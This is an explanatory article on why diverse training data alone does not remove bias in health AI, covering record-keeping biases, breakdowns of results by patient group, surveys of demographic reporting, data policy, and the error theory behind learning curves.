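# Representation gaps in health training data: why diverse data alone does not remove bias, and how data broken down by group can reveal unequal care

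## How health AI learns from patient records, and what "fair" can mean

Health AI is software that estimates something about a patient, such as the risk of a stroke or the presence of a tumor on a scan, from patterns in the records of earlier patients. Developers collect past cases, each with some facts about a patient and the answer they want the program to predict. The program then adjusts its own settings until its predictions come close to those answers. The adjusted program is called a *model*. The past cases, such as 50,000 hospital stays from the last ten years, are its *training data*. The recorded answer for each case is its *label*, such as "yes" for whether the patient was moved to intensive care within six hours.

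How well a model works for a given patient depends partly on whose records it learned from. Researchers usually check this by *group*, meaning patients who share recorded traits such as sex, age band, ethnicity, income or place. Women over 75 are one example, and residents of a rural county are another. A dataset has a *representation gap* when a group's share of it falls well below the group's share of the patients the tool will serve. If people over 80 make up a fifth of a hospital's patients but only one in fifty of the training cases, the model has little data about them to learn from. The natural remedy is to add more patients from the underrepresented group, but whether that is enough depends on what happened to all the patients before their records entered the dataset.

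### From a visit to a row of data

A model usually receives a table with one row per patient or visit and columns such as age, sex, test results and diagnoses. Doctors and nurses enter most of this data while treating patients, mainly to support that treatment. *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use* (Verheij, Curcin and colleagues, 2018) compares the route from care to dataset with a food chain, because contamination at any link carries through to the later ones.

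Gaps in health data can begin before a person sees a doctor. Someone may lose the feeling in one arm for ten minutes and then recover. This may be a transient ischemic attack, or TIA, a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain that can warn of a stroke. If the person dismisses the symptom, cannot leave work or fears the bill, the episode never enters their medical record. The University of Birmingham's *Biased health data is a mirror of society* notes that data can also be missing for people who see a doctor but do not trust the system enough to share their data. Other patients have records that are incomplete. *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* points out that poorer patients with limited access to care leave less data behind, and *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* reports that people who visit often tend to have fuller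 records. Missing entries are also hard to interpret. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* points out that if a record contains no diagnosis of depression, the patient may be well or may have gone to another clinic.

If the person does see a doctor, what the doctor learns depends on what the patient mentions and what the doctor thinks to ask. *Measuring Diagnoses* (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005) follows a hospital stay from admission to final code. In its example of a transient ischemic attack (TIA), a patient may report the headache but leave out the dizziness, or never notice a small loss of vision. A patient who speaks through a hurried interpreter will probably convey less than one who shares the doctor's first language.

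Then someone has to order a test. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this step with four patients and a blood test for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen. Patients A and B get the test, and their values are 4.2 and 1.1. Nobody orders it for C and D, so an analyst who needs a number in every cell enters −1 for both. C may be dangerously ill and D quite well, but their entries are identical. The column now reflects both patients' lactate levels and clinicians' decisions about whom to test. If clinicians test one group less often, more of that group's illness is recorded as −1. This can happen for reasons other than prejudice. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) mentions patients in isolation for an infection, whose vital signs staff check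 less often, so a model may overlook their decline.

Payment rules also affect who gets tested. Verheij and colleagues describe how British rules encouraged family doctors to measure everyone's blood pressure each year, while Dutch rules rewarded it only for patients with chronic diseases such as diabetes. A missing reading therefore meant something different in each country, and averaging the two sets of records over the whole population would have produced a meaningless result.

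A diagnosis is a clinician's judgment about what seems to be wrong. O'Malley and colleagues wrote in 2005 that no blood test or scan could settle whether a patient had had a transient ischemic attack (TIA), so the diagnosis depended on the experience and thoroughness of whoever examined the patient. This matters for AI trained on diagnoses. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) explain that "diagnosed with condition X" is a *proxy label*, a stand-in for what one really wants to know, which is "has condition X". The proxy is biased if doctors miss X more often in some people than in others. Their example is women with conditions that show themselves mainly through pain that the patient has to report.

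After discharge, a coder reads the chart and translates it into codes from the International Classification of Diseases, which hospitals use for statistics and billing. Two doctors can correctly describe the same stroke as an "intracerebral hemorrhage" and a "cerebrovascular accident", but under the ninth edition the coder would enter 431 for the first and 436 for the second. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that the codes mostly serve payment. They can therefore understate or overstate illness, and they usually don't show when the doctor reached the diagnosis. If one group mostly attends hospitals that code sparsely, its members will look healthier in the data than they are.

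A patient's group may also go unrecorded because the form has no fitting box or a clerk leaves the answer as "unknown". Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) note in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* that small groups are also merged into categories such as "other" or "mixed", and that analysts sometimes delete people who fit neither of two gender categories. These patients may be in the training data, but nobody can check how the model treats their groups.

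Finally, software extracts the records from the hospital's system, and analysts clean them, merge them and drop what they think they don't need. Merging alone can remove people, because only patients who appear in every source have complete data. *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* identifies the number of these handovers and the limited oversight between them as two main sources of bias.

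It is difficult to measure the damage at each link and subtract it. Verheij and colleagues list 13 possible sources of bias and acknowledge that very little is known about the size or even the direction of their effects. The sources also overlap. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026), which concerns large models built on whole record systems, argues that the effects of care, test ordering, coding and billing are partly tangled together, which makes it difficult to isolate or correct any one of them.

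### What an average hides

Developers test a model on cases they kept out of training and summarize the results in a few numbers. The *missed-case rate* is the share of ill patients the model classifies as healthy. If 50 patients have sepsis and the model flags 40 of them, the rate is 20%.

Many models give a risk score instead of a yes or no. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well those scores rank patients. It is the chance that a random ill patient has a higher score than a random healthy one. At 0.8, the ill patient has the higher score in 80 of every 100 such pairs; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 patients a 20% risk, about 40 of them have the condition.

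Any of these numbers can look good overall and be poor for some patients. Here is a tool that looks for one disease among 1,000 people who all have it:

| | Ill patients | Found | Share found | Missed-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 810 | 90% | 10% |
| Smaller group | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 870 | 87% | 13% |

The tool is four times as likely to miss patients in the smaller group, but a hospital that sees only the overall score in the last line will think it has bought a decent tool. These patients barely affect that score because they are a tenth of the total. If the tool found none of them, it would still find 81% of cases.

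The first two lines of the table are *disaggregated data*, meaning data reported separately for each group, in categories fine enough to show differences that an average hides. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) calls the idea conceptually simple but stresses that the choices behind it affect the result. One choice is how finely to divide the groups. The 60% in the smaller group could be an average across two communities of 50 patients each, with 80% in one and 40% in the other. But dividing further makes the estimates less certain. If a group has only ten ill patients and the tool finds six, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 26% to 88%, which is consistent with either an excellent tool or a terrible one.

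Whether a model looks fair also depends on the measure used to judge it. Suppose a model rates the risk of everyone in one group ten points too low. Their order within the group stays the same, so the group's AUROC does not change, but more of its ill patients fall below the cutoff for an alarm. A calibration check would reveal this error. However, a model that gives every patient the average risk of their group is perfectly calibrated for each group, even though it cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones within a group.

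A gap between groups can appear even when the model is not defective. Suppose a model gives exactly correct risk estimates for two groups of 500 patients, and an alarm sounds when the risk reaches 20%. In each group, 100 patients have a 60% risk, so the alarm sounds for them and catches the 60 who are ill. The other 400 have a risk of 5% in the first group and 15% in the second, so no alarm sounds for them. They include 20 ill patients in the first group and 60 in the second. The missed-case rate is therefore 20 out of 80, or 25%, in the first group and 60 out of 120, or 50%, in the second.

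Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that this is usual when groups differ in their health. Even the best possible model for each group will usually score differently across groups, however large and representative the dataset is. This does not help the 60 people the alarm missed. A lower cutoff might well be the right response, but more data would not change their result.

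### Whether the model works, and whether the care was right

All these scores compare the model's answers with the labels, so they cannot show whether the labels record good care. Rajkomar and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that wants a model to decide which patients with chest pain should go straight to cardiac catheterization, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart's arteries. The label is whether doctors sent similar patients in the past, and in this example they sent African American women too rarely compared with white men.

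Suppose 100 men and 100 women needed the procedure, and doctors sent 80 of the men and 50 of the women for it. A model that predicted these decisions perfectly would have a missed-case rate of zero, an AUROC of 1 and perfect calibration for both groups, so reporting its results by group would not reveal a problem. Yet it would miss 20 of the men and 50 of the women who needed the procedure. The labels are wrong more often for one group than for the other, which is *label bias*, and the model reproduces it.

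The model question is whether a tool works equally well for each group, judged by its labels. The care question is whether equally ill patients in different groups had the same chance of treatment, tests or follow-up, which matters even if there is no model. A tool can work equally well for each group by its labels even though the groups received unequal care, as the chest-pain model does. A hospital may also treat everyone according to need, yet a model built on its records may still do badly for a group with only a handful of cases.

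Writers on health AI use the word "fair" both for how well a model performs across groups and for the care patients receive. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* defines fairness primarily as similar performance for different types of patients, but adds that traits such as ethnicity should not skew the outcomes of using a model. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* gives an example much closer to equal care, in which two patients with similar conditions get treatments that lead to similar outcomes. Fairness can also depend on access. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* notes that a model can perform comparably for everyone and still widen inequity if only well-funded academic hospitals have it. A claim that a tool is fair is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these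 meanings its maker checked.

The care question is harder to answer. A difference in treatment rates does not settle it, because if the men in the example had had more blocked arteries, doctors would have been right to send more of them for treatment. The comparison has to be between patients of equal *severity*, meaning how advanced or dangerous the illness is, whether or not anyone has measured it correctly. But most of the information about severity in the records comes from tests that clinicians chose to order, and those choices are part of the care in question. Shahin and colleagues prove that when the decision to order a test depends on what the test would measure, the records alone are not enough to determine how that quantity is distributed among untested patients.

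Developers could try to avoid this problem by making the model refer women and men for the procedure at the same rate. Rajkomar and colleagues consider this for the chest-pain case and call the net effect uncertain. Equal rates could correct for past neglect, but they could also send women for a procedure they do not need or lead doctors to dismiss the model's advice. Equal rates are right only if both groups have the same need for the procedure, which nobody has measured.

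Researchers therefore use different evidence for the two questions. For the model question, they survey who is in the datasets, work out in theory which errors more data can correct, and train the same model on different mixes of patients. Audits of finished tools can address both questions, since an auditor can check the label as well as the score. For the care question, researchers compare the treatment of patients whose records suggest they are equally ill, or build statistical models to infer severity from several imperfect signs. They also write fictional cases that differ only in the patient's group.

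## Surveys of who is in the data and whether their group is recorded

Researchers can test whether a model works for Black women or for ten-year-olds only if someone recorded patients' ethnicity, sex and age. To measure how often these details are reported, researchers review published studies, regulatory summaries and dataset descriptions. These sources usually report sex but not ethnicity, and they report results for each group even less often.

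### How often groups are reported

Radiology has more authorized AI products than any other field of medicine. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) found 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products on patients. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients in at least two groups by sex, age or ethnicity, and only 77 also gave the product's results for those groups. Osaka Metropolitan University's press release on the review, *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), implies that all 545 studies described their patients' groups, but only 392 gave these numbers.

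Sex was reported most often. Excluding studies of sex-specific organs such as the prostate, 81% gave the numbers of men and women. Only 14% split their patients into age bands, and 8% gave ethnicity. Only eight studies reported both how many patients came from each ethnic group and how the product performed for each. Recent studies were no more likely than older ones to give results by group, despite years of calls to do so, and funding from the manufacturer made no detectable difference. One author did the searching and sorting, so some papers may be misclassified, but it would take a great many errors to bring 77 out of 545 up to an acceptable level.

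Without results by group, readers can only calculate the worst score a product might have for a small group. Walston and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray product that found 84% of ill patients on average, so it missed 16 out of 100. If 47 of the 100 were women and all the misses were among them, it found 31 of the 47 women, or 66%. In general, if a tool finds a share *S* of all ill patients and a group makes up a share *x* of them, the lowest possible score for that group is 1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Asian patients made up about 14% of a typical dataset in the review, so the tool could have missed every ill Asian patient and still scored 84%. In a table of worst cases, Walston and colleagues show that a product scoring 95% overall could score as low as 49% for Black patients. Nobody has shown that any product is this bad, but readers cannot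 rule it out from the published scores alone.

Even when a dataset's breakdown by group is published, the groups may be too small to reveal a difference between them. Walston and colleagues calculate that a study of a tuberculosis detector needs about 140 infected patients of each sex to reliably detect a gap of ten percentage points between men and women. If one in ten people tested has the disease, that means testing about 1,400 people of each sex. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they found were probably too small. Comparisons by sex are also easier than many others, because the two groups are usually about the same size.

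Models outside radiology are not much better documented. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* reviews 390 published clinical models, most often in cardiology, neurology and respiratory medicine. The ethnic makeup of the training data was reported for about 15% of the models, and the gender makeup for 69%. For American models, the figures were 56% and 77%. Some of that difference may be because hospitals in some other countries rarely ask about ethnicity.

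US hospitals choosing a product can also read public summaries from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that the summaries for 95.5% of devices had no information on the demographics of the patients studied, and 91.3% had no assessment of bias. Disclosure of race or ethnicity appears to be improving. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* puts the share of FDA documents that disclose it at 3.6%, while *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* finds 15.5% among the 168 devices authorized in 2024. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have told the FDA more than the summaries contain, but hospitals see only the summaries.

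*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product approved in Japan that reported results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three reported results by scanner manufacturer. One of these, a lung nodule detector, found 65% of nodules on one manufacturer's machines and 69% on another's. So companies can break down their results when they think a difference is relevant.

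The public datasets that many researchers use to build models also have gaps. *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets* examined 24 datasets and found age data for 21, sex data for 15 and ethnicity data for 12. Hua, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, reviewed 181 datasets of scans and could estimate the share of children in only 116.

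| Survey | What it covers | Sex or gender given | Age given | Ethnicity given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walston and colleagues | 545 studies of radiology products | 81% | 14% | 8% |
| *Gender and racial bias unveiled* | 390 published models | 69% | – | 15% |
| *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets* | 24 public datasets | 63% | 88% | 50% |
| Hua and colleagues | 181 public imaging datasets | – | 64% | – |

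The age figures are not directly comparable because Walston and colleagues required a breakdown by age band. They did not count a study as reporting age if it gave only an average.

### Who is missing

Children are the most clearly underrepresented group. In the datasets where Hua and colleagues could estimate ages, about 4,600 of 489,000 patients were under 18. That is just under 1%, while children make up 22% of the population of the US, where most of these patients had their scans. The comparison is a little unfair for some kinds of scan, such as CT, which children get less often than adults, but the differences are very large. There were about 6 adult images for every child's image in ultrasound, 47 in X-ray, 302 in CT and 2,456 in photographs of the back of the eye.

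Sixteen of the 181 datasets reused images from earlier ones, and in eight cases the new dataset left out patients' ages that the earlier one had included. Developers then combine such datasets into larger collections. MedSAM, a general model for medical images, drew on 26 public datasets, which Hua and colleagues estimate included 14 children among 8,508 patients.

Adults from ethnic minorities are also scarce in heart data. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports on six open datasets of echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. Only one was released with age, sex and ethnicity, and the researchers used hospital records to add or improve this information for two more. In the three datasets with ethnicity, White patients made up 42% to 85% of patients, and no other group exceeded 20%. American Indian and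 Pacific Islander patients were each below 2% in all three. None of the datasets identified transgender or intersex patients.

Numbers this small make it hard even to test a model. One of the datasets, TMED-2, has labeled scans from 577 patients at a Boston hospital, about 24 of them Black. Feeney and colleagues used it to check a model that detects aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. Each of the three standard test sets held four or five scans from Black patients, and the confidence interval for the model's accuracy on those scans ran from 0% to 100%, compared with 63% to 84% for White patients.

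Where patients are treated also matters, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and habits. Stanford HAI (2020), a university institute for AI research, describes a survey of diagnostic models published from 2015 to 2019. Of the 74 US studies surveyed, 56 trained their models on patients from at least one identifiable place. Of those 56, 71% used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states supplied no patients.

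That survey covered only models trained on American patients. Worldwide, very little of the data comes from the poorest countries. In *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong together account for 32% of the models and the US for 18%. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of AI that hospitals were using or regulators had approved. High-income countries supplied 62% of the patient cohorts, upper-middle-income countries 33%, and low-income countries none. Within China and the US, most patients came from affluent regions or cities. Rural Americans are hard to find in the data, partly because researchers don't agree on a definition of "rural". Many of the studies listed in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* don't formally define the term and name only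 a county or part of a state.

Chen and colleagues' figures also show how missing information can distort a survey. They began with 510 studies of AI in practice and excluded 339 because details of the patients or the results were incomplete, so their sample is the better-documented third. When a study did not report race, they inferred it from the country. They estimated that 49% of patients were White and 43% were Asian, but their method would probably have counted a Black patient as White if a European study didn't report race.

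In the commentary *Training Data Tell Us a Lot*, Paprica (2025) relays a rule of thumb from Accessibility Standards Canada, a public body, for judging whether a group's share of the training data is too small. If people with a relevant trait make up over half of the data, a tool needs only standard precautions. If they make up between 20% and 50%, a human should monitor its decisions. If they make up less than 20%, nobody should use the tool for them. Under this rule, a model trained on any of the echocardiogram datasets with known ethnicity should not be used for anyone who isn't White.

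Paprica accepts that the cutoffs should vary with the tool and the potential harm. They are also crude because they ignore the size of the dataset. Ten percent of a million-patient dataset is 100,000 people, which is plenty for many purposes, while half of a 60-patient dataset is only 30. Paprica's more practical suggestion is to compare a tool's training data with the patients at the hospital that wants to use it. A close match suggests the tool may work there and is worth testing first. In the short term, Paprica expects such comparisons to restrict some tools to groups with enough data.

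### When the recorded group is wrong

All these counts rely on the recorded group, which is often missing or wrong. Feeney and colleagues reread the records behind TMED-2 and found that the patients in its "Other" category were mostly Asian or had no ethnicity on file. In another of the six datasets, MIMIC-IV-ECHO, staff entered race and ethnicity at each hospital admission, and a patient's entries did not always agree. The researchers used whichever entry appeared most often.

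Hospitals also differ in how often they record a patient's group. EchoNet-LVH combines scans from Stanford and from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. For one type of scan, 33% of the Stanford patients were "Other" or unspecified, compared with 6% at Cedars-Sinai. Researchers who drop patients without a recorded group would lose a far larger share of patients from Stanford than from Cedars-Sinai.

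The best way to check the ethnicity in hospital records is to ask the patients. Feeney and colleagues note that this information should come from patients themselves but may not in practice. Researchers can send patients a questionnaire, link each answer to that person's record and count how often the two agree. They need to do this separately for each group because a low overall error rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If 900 of 1,000 patients belong to the largest group and all have correct records, while 30 of the other 100 do not, the overall error rate is 3% but the rate among those 100 patients is 30%.

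Errors like these tend to make differences between groups look smaller. In the earlier example, a tool finds 90% of ill patients in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one. If the hospital's records list 100 ill patients in the smaller group but 40 of them belong to the larger one, the tool finds 36 of the 60 true members and 36 of the other 40. Its score for the smaller group then appears to be 72%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to about 18 even though the tool has not improved.

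### The US standard and the census

Whether anyone can compare groups depends partly on which categories government forms offer. US federal agencies follow a common standard for race and ethnicity, and KFF's *Disappearing Federal Data* notes that the revision of March 2024 was the first since 1997. Under the new standard, agencies merge the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin into one, add a Middle Eastern or North African category and normally collect more detail, such as Chinese or Filipino within Asian. Feeney and colleagues call for similar changes to hospital records, so that patients can choose several identities and, ideally, describe themselves in their own words.

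Putting the standard into practice has been slow. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reports that the White House budget office moved a deadline for carrying it out from September 2025 to March 2026, and then to March 2027. Until the Census Bureau dropped its plan, advocates still hoped the new questions would appear in the 2027 American Community Survey, the bureau's large yearly survey of households.

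On September 10, 2026, the government went further and proposed a rule that would remove race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. According to Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census*, it would be the first census without this information since 1790. The rule would also exclude many noncitizens from the count, including people in the country illegally, but not lawful permanent residents.

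Privacy is part of the argument for the change. The rule lists confidentiality and privacy among its subjects, and the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) describes fears about being counted, particularly among noncitizens and families with mixed immigration status. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data*, which opposes the proposal, says officials' stated reasons for removing race and ethnicity questions from federal forms include legal interpretations, paperwork and changed policy priorities. Talking Points Memo also quotes a concern among conservatives that data collected under the Biden-era plans could be skewed to support progressive causes.

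Critics answer that health statistics would lose what the Federation of American Scientists calls the nation's "common denominator". A disease rate is the number of cases divided by the number of people who could have become cases, and hospitals can supply only the number of cases. Suppose a county's hospitals record 900 strokes among White residents and 90 among Native American residents. If the census counts 300,000 White and 10,000 Native American residents, the rates are 3 and 9 per 1,000. The hospital records alone would not show that Native American residents have three times the risk.

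Leaving noncitizens out of the census would also distort disease rates, even if the census kept its race questions. Hospitals would still treat noncitizens, so they would be counted among the cases but not in the population, and groups with many noncitizens would look sicker than they are.

Measuring representation gaps depends on the same population figures. Hua and colleagues could call 1% a shortfall because they knew that children are 22% of the population. Other surveys could supply some of the missing data, but large household surveys use census-based population figures to scale up their samples. KFF's *Proposed Changes to Demographic Data Collection in the Census* (2026) warns that the proposal could hinder efforts to reduce disparities in health and care. Privacy concerns also need to be addressed, because people who are afraid to fill in the form are missing from the population count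 too, but removing the race question would not show who those people are.

### Rules for datasets and AI tools

Other rules are aimed at the people who build and sell health AI. The most detailed advice on describing datasets comes from STANDING Together, the international project behind the paper by Alderman, Palmer and colleagues. It makes 29 voluntary recommendations for dataset creators and users. It asks creators to explain where the data came from, who is in it, who may be missing and why, and how staff recorded traits such as ethnicity. A creator who followed this advice would have told Feeney and colleagues what "Other" meant. The project asks users to identify groups at risk of harm, test their models on those groups and report what the data could not show.

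Article 10 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act sets requirements for the data used to train and test "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the systems will serve and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also check the data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination.

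To look for bias between ethnic groups, a developer has to know patients' ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The EU AI Act therefore allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be sufficient. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them. The same proposal could delay the high-risk rules for medical devices by up to a year, to August 2028.

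A US health department rule known as HTI-1 required companies that sell certified health record software to give users a fact sheet on the predictive tools they supply, starting in 2025. The sheet had to cover how well the training data represented different groups and what the developer had done to make the tool fair. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping these fact sheets, which it calls "model cards", as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, argues that hospital leaders should demand this information directly from vendors as federal requirements narrow. A large hospital chain may be able to insist on it in a contract, but a small rural clinic has less bargaining power. Runquist suggests a separate, tiered approach for small systems and those that serve many poor patients.

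### What a head count leaves out

Even a complete and accurate count of patients does not show how they came to be in the dataset. In TMED-2, 54% of scans from White patients show significant aortic stenosis, compared with 33% from Black patients and 26% from Asian patients. The dataset would look the same whether White patients in Boston have more of the disease or Black and Asian patients who have it are less likely to be referred to a major heart center. In the second case, the people most in need of a scan are missing from the data.

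The two explanations call for different remedies. If the rates of disease really differ, more scans from Black and Asian patients at the same hospital would give a model useful examples. If doctors refer too few of the Black and Asian patients who are sick, more scans from that hospital would repeat the pattern, and someone would have to look for the patients who were never referred. Paprica raises a related problem: labels may mislead when used for a new purpose, even when every group has enough patients. The chest-pain model described by Rajkomar and colleagues could have been trained on equal numbers of men and women and still have sent too few women for treatment.

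## Why more data corrects some errors and not others

Whether more data from a small group makes a model's errors more equal across groups depends on what caused those errors. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides a model's error for each group into variance, bias and noise. More data reliably reduces only the variance.

### Variance, bias and noise

If 100 hospitals each trained the same kind of model on their own random sample of similar patients, and all the models assessed the same woman, their predictions would differ somewhat. This disagreement is the *variance*. It is large when each sample contains few patients like her, because a handful of unusual cases can then sway the prediction. Collecting more cases from her group reduces it.

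*Bias*, in the narrow sense used here, is the error that the typical model among the 100 makes compared with the best possible prediction from the same facts. It usually arises because the model is too simple. Suppose the risk of a complication rises steadily with blood pressure in men, but in women it is high at both low and high pressures. A model that can only fit a straight line will predict risk well for men but poorly for women, however many women are in the data, so the remedy is a more flexible model.

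*Noise* is the error that remains in the best possible prediction, because patients with identical records can turn out differently. If 30% of women with the same record have a disease, giving them all the same yes-or-no answer will be wrong for at least 30% of them. Data from more women with that record would make the 30% estimate more precise but would not reduce the error. Reducing it requires measuring something new that separates the ill from the healthy, such as a substance in the blood.

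A group's error rate is the sum of these parts. (For yes-or-no predictions the full formula adds weights, because random variation sometimes corrects a mistake.) Here is an invented example:

| Source of error | Group A | Group B | Difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 2% | 8% | 6 points | More cases from group B |
| Bias | 2% | 4% | 2 points | A more flexible model |
| Noise | 6% | 9% | 3 points | A new measurement |
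| Total | 10% | 21% | 11 points | |

Data from more group B patients could remove at most six of the eleven points. Differences in noise and variance can also cancel out. If group A had more noise and group B more variance, their error rates could be equal, and adding data from group B would create a gap.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to have equal error rates unless it gets new information or makes avoidable errors. Some fairness methods deliberately add such errors by randomizing predictions. The researchers consider this unjustifiable for clinical tasks such as scoring severity.

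Developers can estimate how much more data would help by training a model on samples of increasing size. The error usually follows a curve of the form *α*/*n*^*β* + *δ*, where *n* is the number of cases, *α* and *β* determine how much error more data can remove and how quickly, and *δ* is the error that remains however much data is added. Each group has its own curve. For a group with *α* = 2, *β* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.05, the error is 25% with 100 cases, 15% with 400 and 7% with 10,000, and it never falls below 5%.

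In one of their tests, a model used US census data to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. As the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000, the gap between men's and women's missed-case rates (here, the share of high earners the model missed) fell by 40%. But the fitted curves implied that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about four percentage points. That figure is rough because the remaining gap is hard to estimate from samples of ordinary size.

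The same researchers also predicted deaths from notes on 25,879 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, and found a pattern of errors that the size of each group would not have predicted. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up 3% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Some gaps between groups shrank as the training set grew. The gaps also varied by illness. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

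### When diverse data should help

The theory does support collecting more data from small groups under some conditions. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, extend the learning curve to separate the effect of a group's own cases from the effect of everyone's. They approximate a group's error as

*σ*²/*n*ₒ^*p* + *τ*²/*n*^*q* + *δ*

where *n*ₒ is the number of cases from the group itself and *n* is the total number of cases. The first term shrinks only with the group's own cases, which might show how a rash looks on dark skin. The second shrinks with any patient's cases, since all of them may help a model learn to find the edge of a rash. The last term is again a floor.

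This formula gives the best *group allocation*, which is the fraction of a fixed-size training set that comes from one group. Suppose a smaller group makes up 10% of patients and a larger one 90%, *p* is 1, and *σ* is the same for both. The average error over all patients is then lowest when the two groups' shares of the training set are in proportion to the square roots of 10% and 90%, a ratio of 1 to 3. The smaller group should therefore supply 25% of the cases.

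The reason is that each additional case from a group improves accuracy for that group less than the one before. In a training set of 1,000 cases, a developer could cut the larger group from 900 to 750 and raise the smaller one from 100 to 250. The smaller group would gain much more accuracy than the larger one would lose, and the first term of the error, averaged over all patients, would fall by 20%. A developer who cares only about overall accuracy therefore still has a reason to overrepresent small groups.

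If new cases are unavailable, developers can give the existing ones more weight. When a group makes up 10% of patients but 1% of the training data, each of its cases can count ten times. Unusual cases then count ten times too, which raises the variance. Rolf and colleagues found that such methods helped most when a group was very scarce, but helped less than starting with a good mix of cases.

If *σ* is zero in the formula, other patients' cases are as useful to a group as its own. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that whether a group's own cases help more depends on how far apart an already trained model places the groups. If *δ* dominates, hardly any mix of the same kind of data will help. Rolf and colleagues also assume that the labels are meaningful for every group, and warn that more thorough collection is unlikely to fix faulty measurement.

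### When one group's records are wrong

Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups have a disease. Doctors record it in 90% of the ill patients in group A and 60% of those in group B, and they never diagnose it in a healthy person. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model knows each patient's group and nothing else relevant to the disease. The developer collects equal numbers from both groups:

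| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly ill | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded as ill | 180 | 120 |
| Predicted risk | 18% | 12% |
| Referred if the cutoff is 15% | Everyone | No one |

Even a perfect learner with unlimited data would predict 18% for group A and 12% for group B, because those are the rates in the records. It would be perfectly calibrated to the records, yet the hospital would refer all 200 ill patients in group A and none of the 200 in group B. A check of missed cases would show that all 120 recorded cases in group B fell below the cutoff, but the developer could easily attribute this to a lower rate of disease in group B, which is sometimes the right explanation.

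More data makes this worse in one respect. With only 100 patients from group B, the recorded rate would reach 15% by chance about one time in five, and the hospital would then refer the group. With 10,000 patients, the rate would almost certainly be between 11% and 13%, so the hospital would not refer the group.

Decomposing error into variance, bias and noise does not reveal this problem. Chen, Johansson and Sontag leave historical bias in labels outside the scope of their work, so they count a prediction as an error when it differs from the record. By that measure, the model in the example has no variance and no bias.

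A developer who knew that doctors recorded 60% of the cases in group B could divide the recorded rate of 12% by 0.6 to get the true rate of 20%. But the records do not show what share of cases doctors missed. A recorded rate of 12% could mean that 20% were ill and doctors found 60% of them, or that 12% were ill and doctors found them all. To tell which, someone would have to examine a sample of patients from group B, whether or not their doctors suspected the disease. If 500 such examinations found about 100 ill people and the records listed only 60 of them, the developer could estimate that doctors record 60% of cases. The choice of label can create the same kind of problem, as when a US program used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were.

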